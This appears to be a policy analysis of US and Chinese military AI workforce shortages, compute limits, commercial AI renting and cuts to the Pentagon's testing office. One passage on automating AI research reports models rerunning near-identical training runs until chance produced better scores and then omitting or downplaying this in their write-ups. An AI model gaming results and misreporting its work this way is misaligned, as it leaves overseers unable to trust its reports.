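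Tech Force's first year shows how long hiring takes. The programme wanted 1,000 people and had received 6,000 applications by February 2026. On 27 May, more than five months after the launch, its director said that it had hired about 200 people but that only about 10 had started work (FedScoop, 2026). The target was 300 to 500 by the end of the summer. By mid-November about 500 engineers had started, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). That was the top of the target range, but only half of the 1,000 people the programme wanted. With six applicants for every place, the delay was probably due more to the government's procedures than to a lack of interest.

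The delays take up a larger share of a short term. If each recruit spent the first six months of a two-year term waiting for a clearance and unable to do the intended work, the Pentagon would need about 133 engineers on the payroll to have 100 fully at work, and would have to hire 67 a year. If every recruit stayed for the four years that the rules allow, it would need about 114 on the payroll and would have to hire 29 a year. SDC, the company that programmed SAGE, kept half its trainees for four years. War Force recruits have no right to a federal job after their terms end, although some may find one.

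War Force's hiring is also small next to the Pentagon's losses. If it hired 800 engineers, a generous reading of "hundreds", that would equal about a tenth of the 7,600 IT staff who reportedly left. The comparison is rough because many of those who left ran networks or managed IT contracts, whereas the recruits will build and install software, in some cases alongside combat units. The Pentagon may end up with more people who can work on AI but fewer who can keep its ordinary systems running.

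The Army has also commissioned technology executives as officers in a unit called Detachment 201, adding three more in June 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). These few part-time executives can advise generals on what to buy, but they add almost nothing to the number of engineers.

Barnow and colleagues expect an employer with a real shortage to raise pay, relax qualifications and advertise more widely, and the Pentagon is now doing all three. But it created much of its current need by paying staff to leave and freezing recruitment. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Nextgov/FCW that the government had lacked critical technology skills for years before these cuts, and he is right, since the Commission gave its warning in 2021. The cuts widened a gap that the Pentagon had never measured, and the new schemes will not show how much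 of it they fill.

### What is known about China

China has no equivalent of GAO, and the PLA does not publish staff numbers by skill. Most of the open evidence on its AI work comes from articles by Chinese officers and engineers in professional journals and from PLA procurement notices. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has made the most systematic use of both.

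*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick, reviews 59 Chinese journal articles on the obstacles to military AI. The articles raise concerns about poor data, weak communications networks and systems that commanders might not trust. The study mentions their concerns about the workforce but does not analyse those concerns, so it cannot show whether a lack of engineers is a large or small problem for the PLA.

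The articles are limited evidence because Chinese editors do not publish everything that officers think, and an officer who wants money for a project has reason to stress how far behind the PLA is. Some of the technical obstacles may also be caused by staff shortages. Military data has to be collected, cleaned and labeled, and an army with too few people to do that would complain about its data.

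CSET's second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won many of the contracts, but so did universities and younger private companies. Like the Pentagon, the PLA can therefore draw on engineers throughout the economy without hiring them.

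These awards show that the PLA is buying a lot of AI, but not how many engineers it has or needs. A notice for a small software package counts the same as one for a large system, and the most sensitive contracts are secret. The total would be about 14,000 engineer-years of work if each contract took five engineers one year, and about 143,000 if each took fifty.

CSET also studied thousands of requests for proposals, in which the PLA invites companies and institutes to bid for AI projects. Many set deadlines of three to six months. No supplier could recruit and train a team in three months and still deliver a product, so these deadlines suggest that the PLA expects bidders to already have engineers who know the field. They also suggest that it often wants suppliers to adapt existing technology.

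Two less flattering explanations are possible: military buyers set deadlines that nobody can meet, or they want small prototypes that never reach a combat unit. Matching each request to a later award, and then to a working system, would help show which explanation is right. If the PLA had to advertise the same project repeatedly because nobody suitable applied, that would be good evidence of a shortage among its suppliers. If companies delivered prototypes that units could not use, the shortage would be inside the PLA.

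Five months after the US launched Tech Force, about ten of its recruits were at work. Some Chinese suppliers have less time than that to deliver a finished product. This suggests that buying from organisations that already employ engineers can be faster than hiring them, and the Pentagon can buy this way too. It does not show that China has more engineers, because it compares hiring with buying.

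### The education of PLA personnel

Suppliers can build an AI system, but soldiers have to operate it, and officers have to decide what to ask for and whether it works. The PLA's problem here resembles the Pentagon's. PLA conscripts serve two years, the same as a War Force term, and units spend part of that time training them. Since 2021 the PLA has taken in conscripts twice a year instead of once, so that fewer units have to absorb a whole year's beginners at the same time.

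The PLA has tried to improve its personnel's technical skills. Recruiters favour university students and graduates, especially in science and engineering. Civilian vocational colleges train future sergeants for technical posts under agreements with the military. The PLA also hires civilians directly for research, teaching and technical support. In 2024 it created the Information Support Force to run its networks, and in 2025 it announced an engineering university for that force.

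These measures show what the PLA thinks it lacks, but they are little evidence of whether it has solved the problem. More graduates among conscripts would not by themselves supply people who can test a machine-learning system. General education figures hide this mismatch, because a civil engineering graduate raises the PLA's average level of education without adding to its AI workforce.

Foreign specialists have found years of complaints about the quality of PLA officers in the PLA's own newspapers. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has drawn attention to a stock phrase, the "five incapables", for the complaint that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Timothy Heath of RAND argued in 2025 that the PLA still puts loyalty to the Communist Party ahead of preparing for war,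 partly by spending time on political study that could go to military skills.

Both arguments concern command and training in general. An officer who struggles to make decisions may also struggle to use a system that recommends them, or may rely on it too much, but neither Blasko nor Heath measured that. The PLA's newspapers publish such criticism to push units to improve, so its frequency is a poor measure of the PLA's weakness, and Western readers who take every complaint at face value could easily overestimate that weakness.

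### How far a comparison can go

In much of the open evidence, the US military looks shorter of AI engineers than China's, partly because the United States publishes more about its problems. US auditors can demand records from the Pentagon, and US officials speak at conferences about unfilled posts. The PLA may have just as many vacancies and not disclose them. The table shows what outsiders can learn about each military.

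| Evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI specialists | The Pentagon had not completed a count by September 2025 | No published count |
| Related vacancies | 24,000 in a cyber workforce of about 240,000 | No published total |
| Staff departures | Quarterly figures for civilians, by broad occupation | No comparable figures |
| Pay and terms of service | Published in job notices | Published for some posts |
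| Purchases of AI | Public contract records, except for secret work | 2,857 award notices and thousands of requests, except for secret work |
| Criticism of staff quality | Independent audits, press reports, expert panels | Military newspapers and journals, under censorship |

The published figures for the two countries are hard to compare, because the Pentagon's cyber vacancies are jobs inside the military, while China's contract notices are for work by outsiders. Contracts are the closest match. A researcher could compare similar American and Chinese purchases by how long suppliers had to deliver, how many bid and how often the buyer had to advertise again. That would compare the two countries' suppliers, but it would not show whether either military has enough people to choose among those suppliers.

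Job notices could fill some of that gap. The PLA advertises many of its civilian posts, so researchers could count the ones that call for AI skills and see how many it advertises again the following year. They could do the same for the Pentagon if it labeled its AI posts. Both counts would miss serving officers, who make many of the purchasing decisions.

For now, the evidence supports a firmer conclusion about the United States than about China. The Pentagon has lost technical staff faster than it has replaced them, mostly by choice, and hiring new ones takes many months. It probably lacks experienced AI specialists more than beginners, because applicants are plentiful and the pay cap affects senior people most. Nobody knows how large the shortage is. In China, the PLA's writers have raised concerns about the workforce and its recruiters are looking for more technical people, which suggests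 it also wants more skilled staff than it has. But no public source shows whether its shortage is larger or smaller than the Pentagon's, or whether it matters more to the PLA than American export controls on advanced chips.

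## Whether people limit military AI more than hardware

A military can be short of AI engineers without that shortage being what holds its AI back. The argument that people are the main limit rests on three premises:

1. Military AI needs skilled people, and states cannot readily hire them.
2. States can buy hardware, and can replace it when it wears out or an enemy destroys it.
3. One more unit of skill therefore adds more to military AI than one more unit of hardware.

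The Pentagon's capped pay, slow clearances and half-filled recruitment schemes support the claim that it struggles to hire skilled engineers. But a state can get some of the skilled work it needs without hiring anyone, by contracting companies or using software.

### Renting skill from AI companies

The Pentagon rents commercial AI models on a large scale through its GenAI.mil platform. About 3 million military and civilian staff have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). The Pentagon opened the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

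James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. They used models the department had built for itself. By September, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. In the same week, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. By either count, the number of users had grown more than twentyfold.

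The growth came during the Pentagon's civilian staff cuts, so a shortage of government engineers cannot have been the limit on the spread of these tools. The evidence is mostly about office work, though, because the Pentagon set up the platform mainly for back-office tasks. A count of users also does not measure how much the tools helped them.

The Pentagon pays for more advanced help through agreements that are exempt from most federal procurement rules. In July 2025 it signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Their combined maximum of $800 million is about a third of 1 per cent of the $250 billion that companies invested in AI in 2024. GAO also cites a Stanford University finding that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of that year's notable AI models. The Pentagon can pay to use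 such models even though it could not have hired the engineers who built them.

### Using AI agents as engineers

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, now do much of the engineering that a military would otherwise have to hire for or contract out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long people take to finish them, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. That length doubled every four months on METR's original chart, an eightfold rise in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

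The method no longer gives reliable estimates for the newest models. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, but R&D World reported an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper figure is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider the estimate robust. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

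METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment on how much faster people work with a better model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models, and each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If the same speed-up held in a defence programme, 50 engineers could do the work of 90.

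AI's success at making programs run faster may not carry over to military work, because a program's speed is easy to measure and few military questions are so easy to settle. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the best model earned 65 per cent of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A month later, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

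Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point with the AI companies' own data. At an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI measured in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google did. The exact ratios mean little because the companies and the benchmarks measure different tasks, but they are consistent with Epoch's finding that models do worse on ordinary work than on tests.

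In Epoch's hardest test, models had to invent a new post-training method, a way of improving a model after its main training. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to do this. They compared the results with a recently published human method, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

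GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from inadmissible tricks. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although they had reasoned in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Newer models still fell short of the published paper's result, though they had probably seen the paper in training. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which used up some of the expert time that agents are supposed to save.

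Few military programmes need a new training method, so AI agents' failure to devise one matters less to the Pentagon than to OpenAI. Most programmes need people to apply known methods, connect systems and repair faults, and agents are good at the parts of this work that a test can check. Agents could probably have fixed many of the open faults in the F-35's logistics software, but they could not have decided what the software should do for mechanics.

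AI agents also need chips to run on. A military that uses them in place of engineers needs fewer people but more compute, so the substitution works only if the military has spare compute.

### What renting costs

Disputes over terms of use can limit the military's access to AI. Anthropic had signed one of the four agreements of July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

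Whoever was right, the Pentagon had money and a working product and still lost access to outside expertise it was paying for. It could turn to the other three companies, which now supply GenAI.mil, but a country with only one capable supplier would have no alternative. Even with several suppliers, switching takes engineers, because staff who have built a system around one model must adjust and retest it for another.

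Governments can also cut off a model for reasons unrelated to defence contracts. In June 2026 a US export-control directive took Fable 5 out of public use (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Organisations that relied on the public version had to find a replacement.

Renting can also be slow. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026), but it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

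Contracting for AI takes expertise. GAO found that agencies get upgrades faster when they let suppliers propose AI features, but that contracts without terms written for AI raise the risk of unexpected costs and "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time. The Pentagon was not systematically recording what it learned from its AI purchases, and it agreed to start. So the military still needs people who can tell whether a model is getting worse, even though renting removes much of the need for people who can build one.

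The Chinese state has more power over its companies than the US government does, and a Chinese firm would find it hard to publicly refuse the PLA the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. That makes renting less risky for the PLA, as long as its suppliers have the chips they need.

### How easily a state can buy hardware

In wartime, a factory can replace a lost drone in days or weeks, whereas training an experienced engineer takes years. But a state can replace hardware only if someone will sell it or the state can make its own.

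In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of its most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has since tightened and loosened the rules several times, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Sam Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown centre that studied the PLA's contracts, writes in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that China still depends on foreign semiconductors for high-end AI. He thinks the controls have impeded China's ambitions "to some degree" and also doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled people. Bresnick does not say which problem is worse.

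*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares computing power with oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated in few hands and possible to control. The institute acknowledges that others regard chips as a global commodity that no government can usefully restrict. The comparison fits the training of very large models, which takes thousands of advanced chips in one place, better than it fits many weapons. A model that recognises vehicles from a drone can run on a single older chip, which China can make or buy. Export controls may therefore slow the PLA's most ambitious projects but have little effect on its simplest.

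The United States can buy chips but is short of places to use them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the September 2026 conference that both the department and industry would find it hard to secure compute capacity. Harper reported that Stanley wanted staff to use smaller models where those were good enough, to reduce running costs.

The need for chips grows with use. As a rough calculation, if each of the Pentagon's 500,000 heavy users got a million tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and one chip produced 1,000 a second, serving them would keep about 5,800 chips busy day and night. If agents raised each person's use tenfold, the Pentagon would need about 58,000 chips, but far fewer than ten times as many engineers to look after them.

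Secrecy makes the shortage of computing capacity worse. The Pentagon plans to put commercial models on its separate networks for secret and top secret work, and into its most restricted programmes. Each network needs its own machines in secure buildings, so it can't use spare chips in a public cloud or on another network. It also needs cleared staff to run those machines, so the shortage is partly one of people.

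Data is harder for the Pentagon to buy than chips or models, because only the military has recordings from its own radars or the maintenance records of its own aircraft. Andrew Mapes, then acting deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, said that none of its AI tools would succeed unless the department put its own data in order, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*. Mapes also said the department would need more AI infrastructure for the growth it expected. The department had recently split its main analytics platform, Advana, into three parts after the platform took on too many purposes. Organising data takes skilled people, so the data shortage may partly be a shortage of people.

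Even when chips are available, the other hardware a weapon needs can run short. Software that finds vehicles in video is useless in areas without camera coverage. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but according to press reports it had delivered only hundreds. Many small drones also depend on motors, batteries and magnets made in China, much as China's large models depend on American chip designs.

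Power limits AI on drones and in data centres. If a small drone uses 200 watts to fly for 30 minutes, adding a computer that draws 50 watts would cut the flight to 24 minutes. A data centre with 10,000 chips that use a kilowatt each needs 10 megawatts before cooling, more than many military bases have to spare. Over time, spending on better batteries and new power lines can solve both problems, just as spending on training can produce more engineers.

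### What one more engineer is worth

Even if engineers were hard to hire and hardware were easy to buy, it would not follow that an extra engineer adds more than extra hardware. That depends on how much hardware each engineer already has. The formula that Whitfill and Wu used for research effort makes this exact. With L people, K units of compute, a weight γ on compute and an elasticity of substitution σ:

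(gain from one more person) / (gain from one more unit of compute) = ((1−γ)/γ) × (K/L)^(1/σ)

The value of an extra person relative to an extra chip rises with K/L, the compute per person. If people and chips substitute poorly, with σ at 0.5, doubling the compute per person quadruples this relative value. If they substitute well, with σ at Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58, the same change raises it by only about 30 per cent. In the extreme case of the smallest-input model, an extra person adds nothing until compute is plentiful, after which output depends only on the number of people.

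If an engineer costs ten times as much a year as a chip, hiring one is a better use of money than buying chips only if the engineer adds more than ten chips would. When a state has to pay more to attract engineers, it gets less for each dollar, which weakens the case for spending the next dollar on them.

The best-known evidence that people are the greater limit is a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, which CSET published in 2023. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) is based on the same survey. Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. Asked what they would do first if their budget doubled, 52 per cent said they would hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would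 buy compute. The budget question comes closest to testing the value of adding staff or compute.

Compute still mattered to many of the researchers. Seventy-six per cent had at least sometimes revised projects in the previous two years because they lacked it, although 43 per cent had never rejected a project for that reason. Those who used the most compute worried most about getting more, and more often put it first in their budgets.

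The survey offers little evidence about armed forces, because only 14 of the 410 people who completed it worked in government. From a pool of about 31,000 researchers, 533 replied, or less than 2 per cent, and some of those replies were incomplete. Most respondents were academics, who tend to choose projects that suit the computers they have. They also answered before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that compute had driven AI's progress in the past decade, but only 40 per cent expected it to do so in the next. Companies have since invested heavily in compute. GAO cites a Stanford estimate that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five months, or increases about fivefold a year.

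Newer evidence from OpenAI fits the idea that people and hardware depend on each other. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, and that the company said the rise coincided with more use of its coding agents and more compute. Because both grew at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. OpenAI expects compute to become a bigger constraint as others ease.

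*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the gain to AI's own contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. If extra labour from AI sped up research that much, a shortage of labour had probably been holding it back. This supports the view that people are the limit, but the evidence comes from a company that already had a great many chips.

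### The limit at each stage

Whether people or hardware set the limit depends on the stage of the work. The table gives the likeliest binding input at each one.

| Stage | United States | China | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Compute and researchers together, in companies | Advanced chips | Moderate for both |
| Adapting a model | Usable data and secure computing | Probably data | Weak for both |
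| Fitting it into weapons and command systems | Engineers and managers who know the system | Unknown | Moderate for the US, mostly from older software |
| Operating it | Compute for large models, drones and sensors for weapons | Unknown | Official statements for the US |
| Checking it | Skilled testers | Unknown | Moderate for the US |

**Training.** Armed forces can use a company's frontier model instead of training their own, so this stage limits a military only through what its suppliers can offer. American companies have the chips, and their researchers now hand much of the work to AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can do the incremental work between major breakthroughs and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. For China, the evidence clearly points toward hardware as the limit, since another government is withholding chips.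 The size of the effect is unclear because Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models despite the controls.

Adapting a model used to need specialists, but agents are taking over the work. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents improve openly available models by themselves, the best score rose from 9.9 to 23.2 per cent in about six months, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded instruction. An agent can adapt a model to military data only on a network that is allowed to hold the data, so secure computing probably matters more here than headcount. Chinese officers' complaints about data are weak evidence that the same is true in China.

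In the United States, a shortage of skilled people is the likeliest limit on fitting AI into weapons and command systems. The Pentagon's Agent Network project aims to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven, which combines battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. Someone has to understand what the older system does, get the contractor's code and decide what an agent may do without human approval. The F-35's logistics software ran into trouble at this stage, partly because of poor management. No comparable record exists for the PLA. If the PLA mostly buys technology that suppliers only need to adapt, as its short deadlines suggest, it needs less engineering at this stage, but still some.

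Stanley's warning about capacity suggests that compute is the most likely limit on operating large models in the United States. For drones, the limit is more likely to be the number of aircraft, or the sensors and power they carry. In operating these systems, people matter more as users than as engineers. Bresnick suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may stop it from making full use of software that recommends decisions, a problem that neither more chips nor more engineers would fix.

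AI agents are weakest at judging whether a test is the right one. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. More compute lets testers run more trials, but people still have to choose and interpret them. Renting is also least suitable for checking AI, because the company that built the model has an interest in the result.

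## How staff shortages weaken military testing

The supply of skilled testers is probably the limiting factor in US testing of military AI. Officials can still field a system on time by testing it less, so a shortage of testers is harder to notice than a shortage of builders, and easier to tolerate until a system fails in use.

### How building could crowd out testing

Building an AI system and testing it take many of the same skills, so an office that is short of engineers has to divide its staff between the two jobs. Managers fill the building posts first, because a senior sponsor will notice if the builders miss a deadline, while an empty testing post causes no visible delay. The few remaining testers cannot run their own trials of every system, so officials rely on the supplier's results.

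Suppose each system needs five engineers to build it and two to test it, and the same people can do either job. An office with 42 engineers can build and fully test six systems a year. The table shows what happens if the head of the office promises more than six.

| Systems promised | Engineers building | Engineers testing | Testers per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 12 | 2 |
| 7 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
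| 8 | 40 | 2 | 0.25 |

If the office promises eight systems instead of six, it raises its output by a third but cuts the testing of each system by seven-eighths. Anyone who judges the office by the number of systems it fields will see the increase but not the reduction in testing.

There is good evidence that building and testing military AI require similar skills. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its 2025 annual report, DOT&E asks the Pentagon to recruit and keep testers who know software engineering, data analytics and AI. War Force, the Pentagon's recruitment scheme for builders, also wants software engineers, and the civilian bodies that evaluate AI compete for the same people.

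Testing AI and building it require overlapping but not identical skills. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said the office advised the services on problems such as choosing an affordable sample of test flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. That work takes knowledge of statistics and weapons as well as programming. William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under President Biden, told the magazine that such experts are "people you can't just grab off the street". A software engineer can probably move from testing AI to building it more easily than a builder can replace an experienced tester.

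The Pentagon is also under pressure to field systems quickly. GAO reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set new timelines for AI development and called for an "AI first" fighting force. Two months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle", according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Testing has powerful support in Congress, but Congress does not decide which Pentagon vacancies managers fill first.

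There is much less evidence that managers neglect testing posts in particular. CDAO does not appear to publish how many of its staff test AI, or how many of its posts for building AI are vacant. In 2025 it lost both its head of acquisitions and assurance and the director of the Defense Digital Service, which builds software, so the departures were not limited to people who check systems. Vacancy figures for builders and testers in the same office, under the same pay rules, would settle the question.

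There is also no direct evidence that officials then rely on suppliers' tests, only that they would find it hard to do their own. In response to a GAO survey, the Air Force complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Pentagon was also failing to collect lessons from its AI purchases, including lessons about contract terms on testing, according to GAO. Officials who forgot to ask for the right to run their own tests would therefore have no easy way to warn those running the next programme.

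### The cut to the Pentagon's testing office

Hegseth ordered cuts that removed most of DOT&E's civilian staff. The armed services test their own new weapons, and DOT&E's action officers, each responsible for a set of programmes, oversee the tests. They check that a service designed a test properly, carried it out as designed and drew conclusions that the data support. The office then writes its own assessment, which Congress uses when deciding what to fund. By law, a weapon cannot go into full production without the office's sign-off, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

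Hegseth ordered the cut on 27 May 2025 in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The memo limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 service members. It also required contracting officers to end all contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

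Published figures for the size of the office before the cut differ widely. GAO reviewed the reorganisation a year later and counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* gives the lower figure of 94, which counts people rather than posts: 82 civilians and 12 service members. The authorised civilian posts listed by area in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89.

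| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The figures fit together if GAO's table leaves out a group of 37 posts. The office would then have had 82 people in the table's 89 posts and 24 in the other 37, for a total of 106 people in 126 posts. The missing group could be civilians on the payroll of the armed services, since the memo ordered them back to their services. This is a guess, and it does not explain why CBS News counted 118 civilians. Depending on the count used, the reduction to 30 posts cut the office's authorised posts by 66 to 76 per cent.

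The office has since regained some posts. In January 2026 it had 45 civilian posts, compared with the 30 civilians and 15 service members in Hegseth's memo. Cyber assessment was almost back to its old size by then, while land warfare had about a quarter of its former posts. The reorganisation also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies and which may have held some of the office's AI expertise.

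The contractors were probably the larger loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine put their number at 100 to 200, and Hegseth expected the whole reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year from a budget of about $377 million. If a civilian post costs $250,000 a year, abolishing 96 posts would save only $24 million, so more than nine-tenths of the saving would have to come from contracts, chiefly with research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE.

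### What the remaining staff could oversee

GAO reports that the list of weapons programmes DOT&E oversees had between 237 and 266 entries from 2021 to 2024, then shrank from 265 to 173 in the 2025 financial year. The number of programmes per post, excluding the front office and the unassigned post, is a rough measure of workload.

| Date | Posts | Programmes | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
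| May 2025 | 72 | 265 | 3.7 |
| June 2025 | 22 | 173 | 7.9 |
| January 2026 | 37 | 173 | 4.7 |

The workload in June 2025 was probably heavier than the table suggests, because DOT&E had not yet shortened its list. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the Pentagon told her on 5 August that the list had 251 programmes, and two days later DOT&E published a new one without 94 of them. With 251 programmes, each of the 22 posts would have covered 11.4 on average. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that has archived the lists, counts a fall from 251 to 152, so the totals depend on the date and method of counting.

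By January 2026, the workload per post looked close to normal, but only because the oversight list was shorter. With 265 programmes still on the list, each post would have had 7.2. The reduction was partly legitimate, because some programmes had finished testing, some had merged and the Pentagon had cancelled others. DOT&E also decided that some programmes no longer needed oversight, and nobody outside the office can tell how many of these it would have dropped with its old staff. It dropped the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, for example, while the aircraft was still in development.

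The ratio is crude because overseeing a bomber takes far more work than overseeing a radio, and because it leaves out the contractors. With 150 contractors included, the middle of the magazine's range, the office had about 1.2 programmes per person before the cut.

Staff accounts suggest that oversight became shallower. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar areas, or both. They reported a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radars and protecting one's own. These officers had just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to stress the harm, but their account agrees with the staffing figures.

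Some of the harm came from the loss of a contractor and had little to do with the number of civilian staff. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed DOT&E's raw test data, so when the Pentagon stopped the institute's contract, the remaining action officers lost central access to the data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for reading classified material. The office had depended on the institute for both records and analysis, and the remaining staff could not do their jobs properly without it.

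DOT&E also does not oversee much of the newest work. The Pentagon's fast-track route, the middle tier of acquisition, lets programmes skip many of the usual steps and is meant to take no more than five years. GAO found in 2026 that the Pentagon was using it more. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Without a comparable figure from before the staff cut, it is impossible to say how much of that gap the cut caused. The law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes, and action officers worry that the services could use the fast track to avoid realistic tests.

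GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. It did not report a case of this, but few cases would be likely after a year, because new weapons take time to reach units and some faults appear only in combat. Undocumented faults are also hard for auditors to find.

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, leaving outsiders with less information about military testing. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, but the law requires a public version, and these reports were already unclassified. If DOT&E does not publish its next report, only people with access to it will be able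 to judge whether the office's assessments have become less detailed.

### The Pentagon's case for the cut

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work at DOT&E that slowed the delivery of weapons. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and former head of weapons buying, partly agrees. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had expanded over the years and that scaling it back might make some sense. He called the office valuable but burdensome.

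Delay also puts troops at risk, because they fight with the old weapon while they wait for the new one. Hegseth openly accepted this trade: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon that goes to units early and improves there may serve them better than one that arrives late and fully tested. The F-35's logistics software shows that users can find faults that years of official testing did not prevent. This argument is weakest for weapons that troops would first use in a major war, because they would discover the faults too late to fix them.

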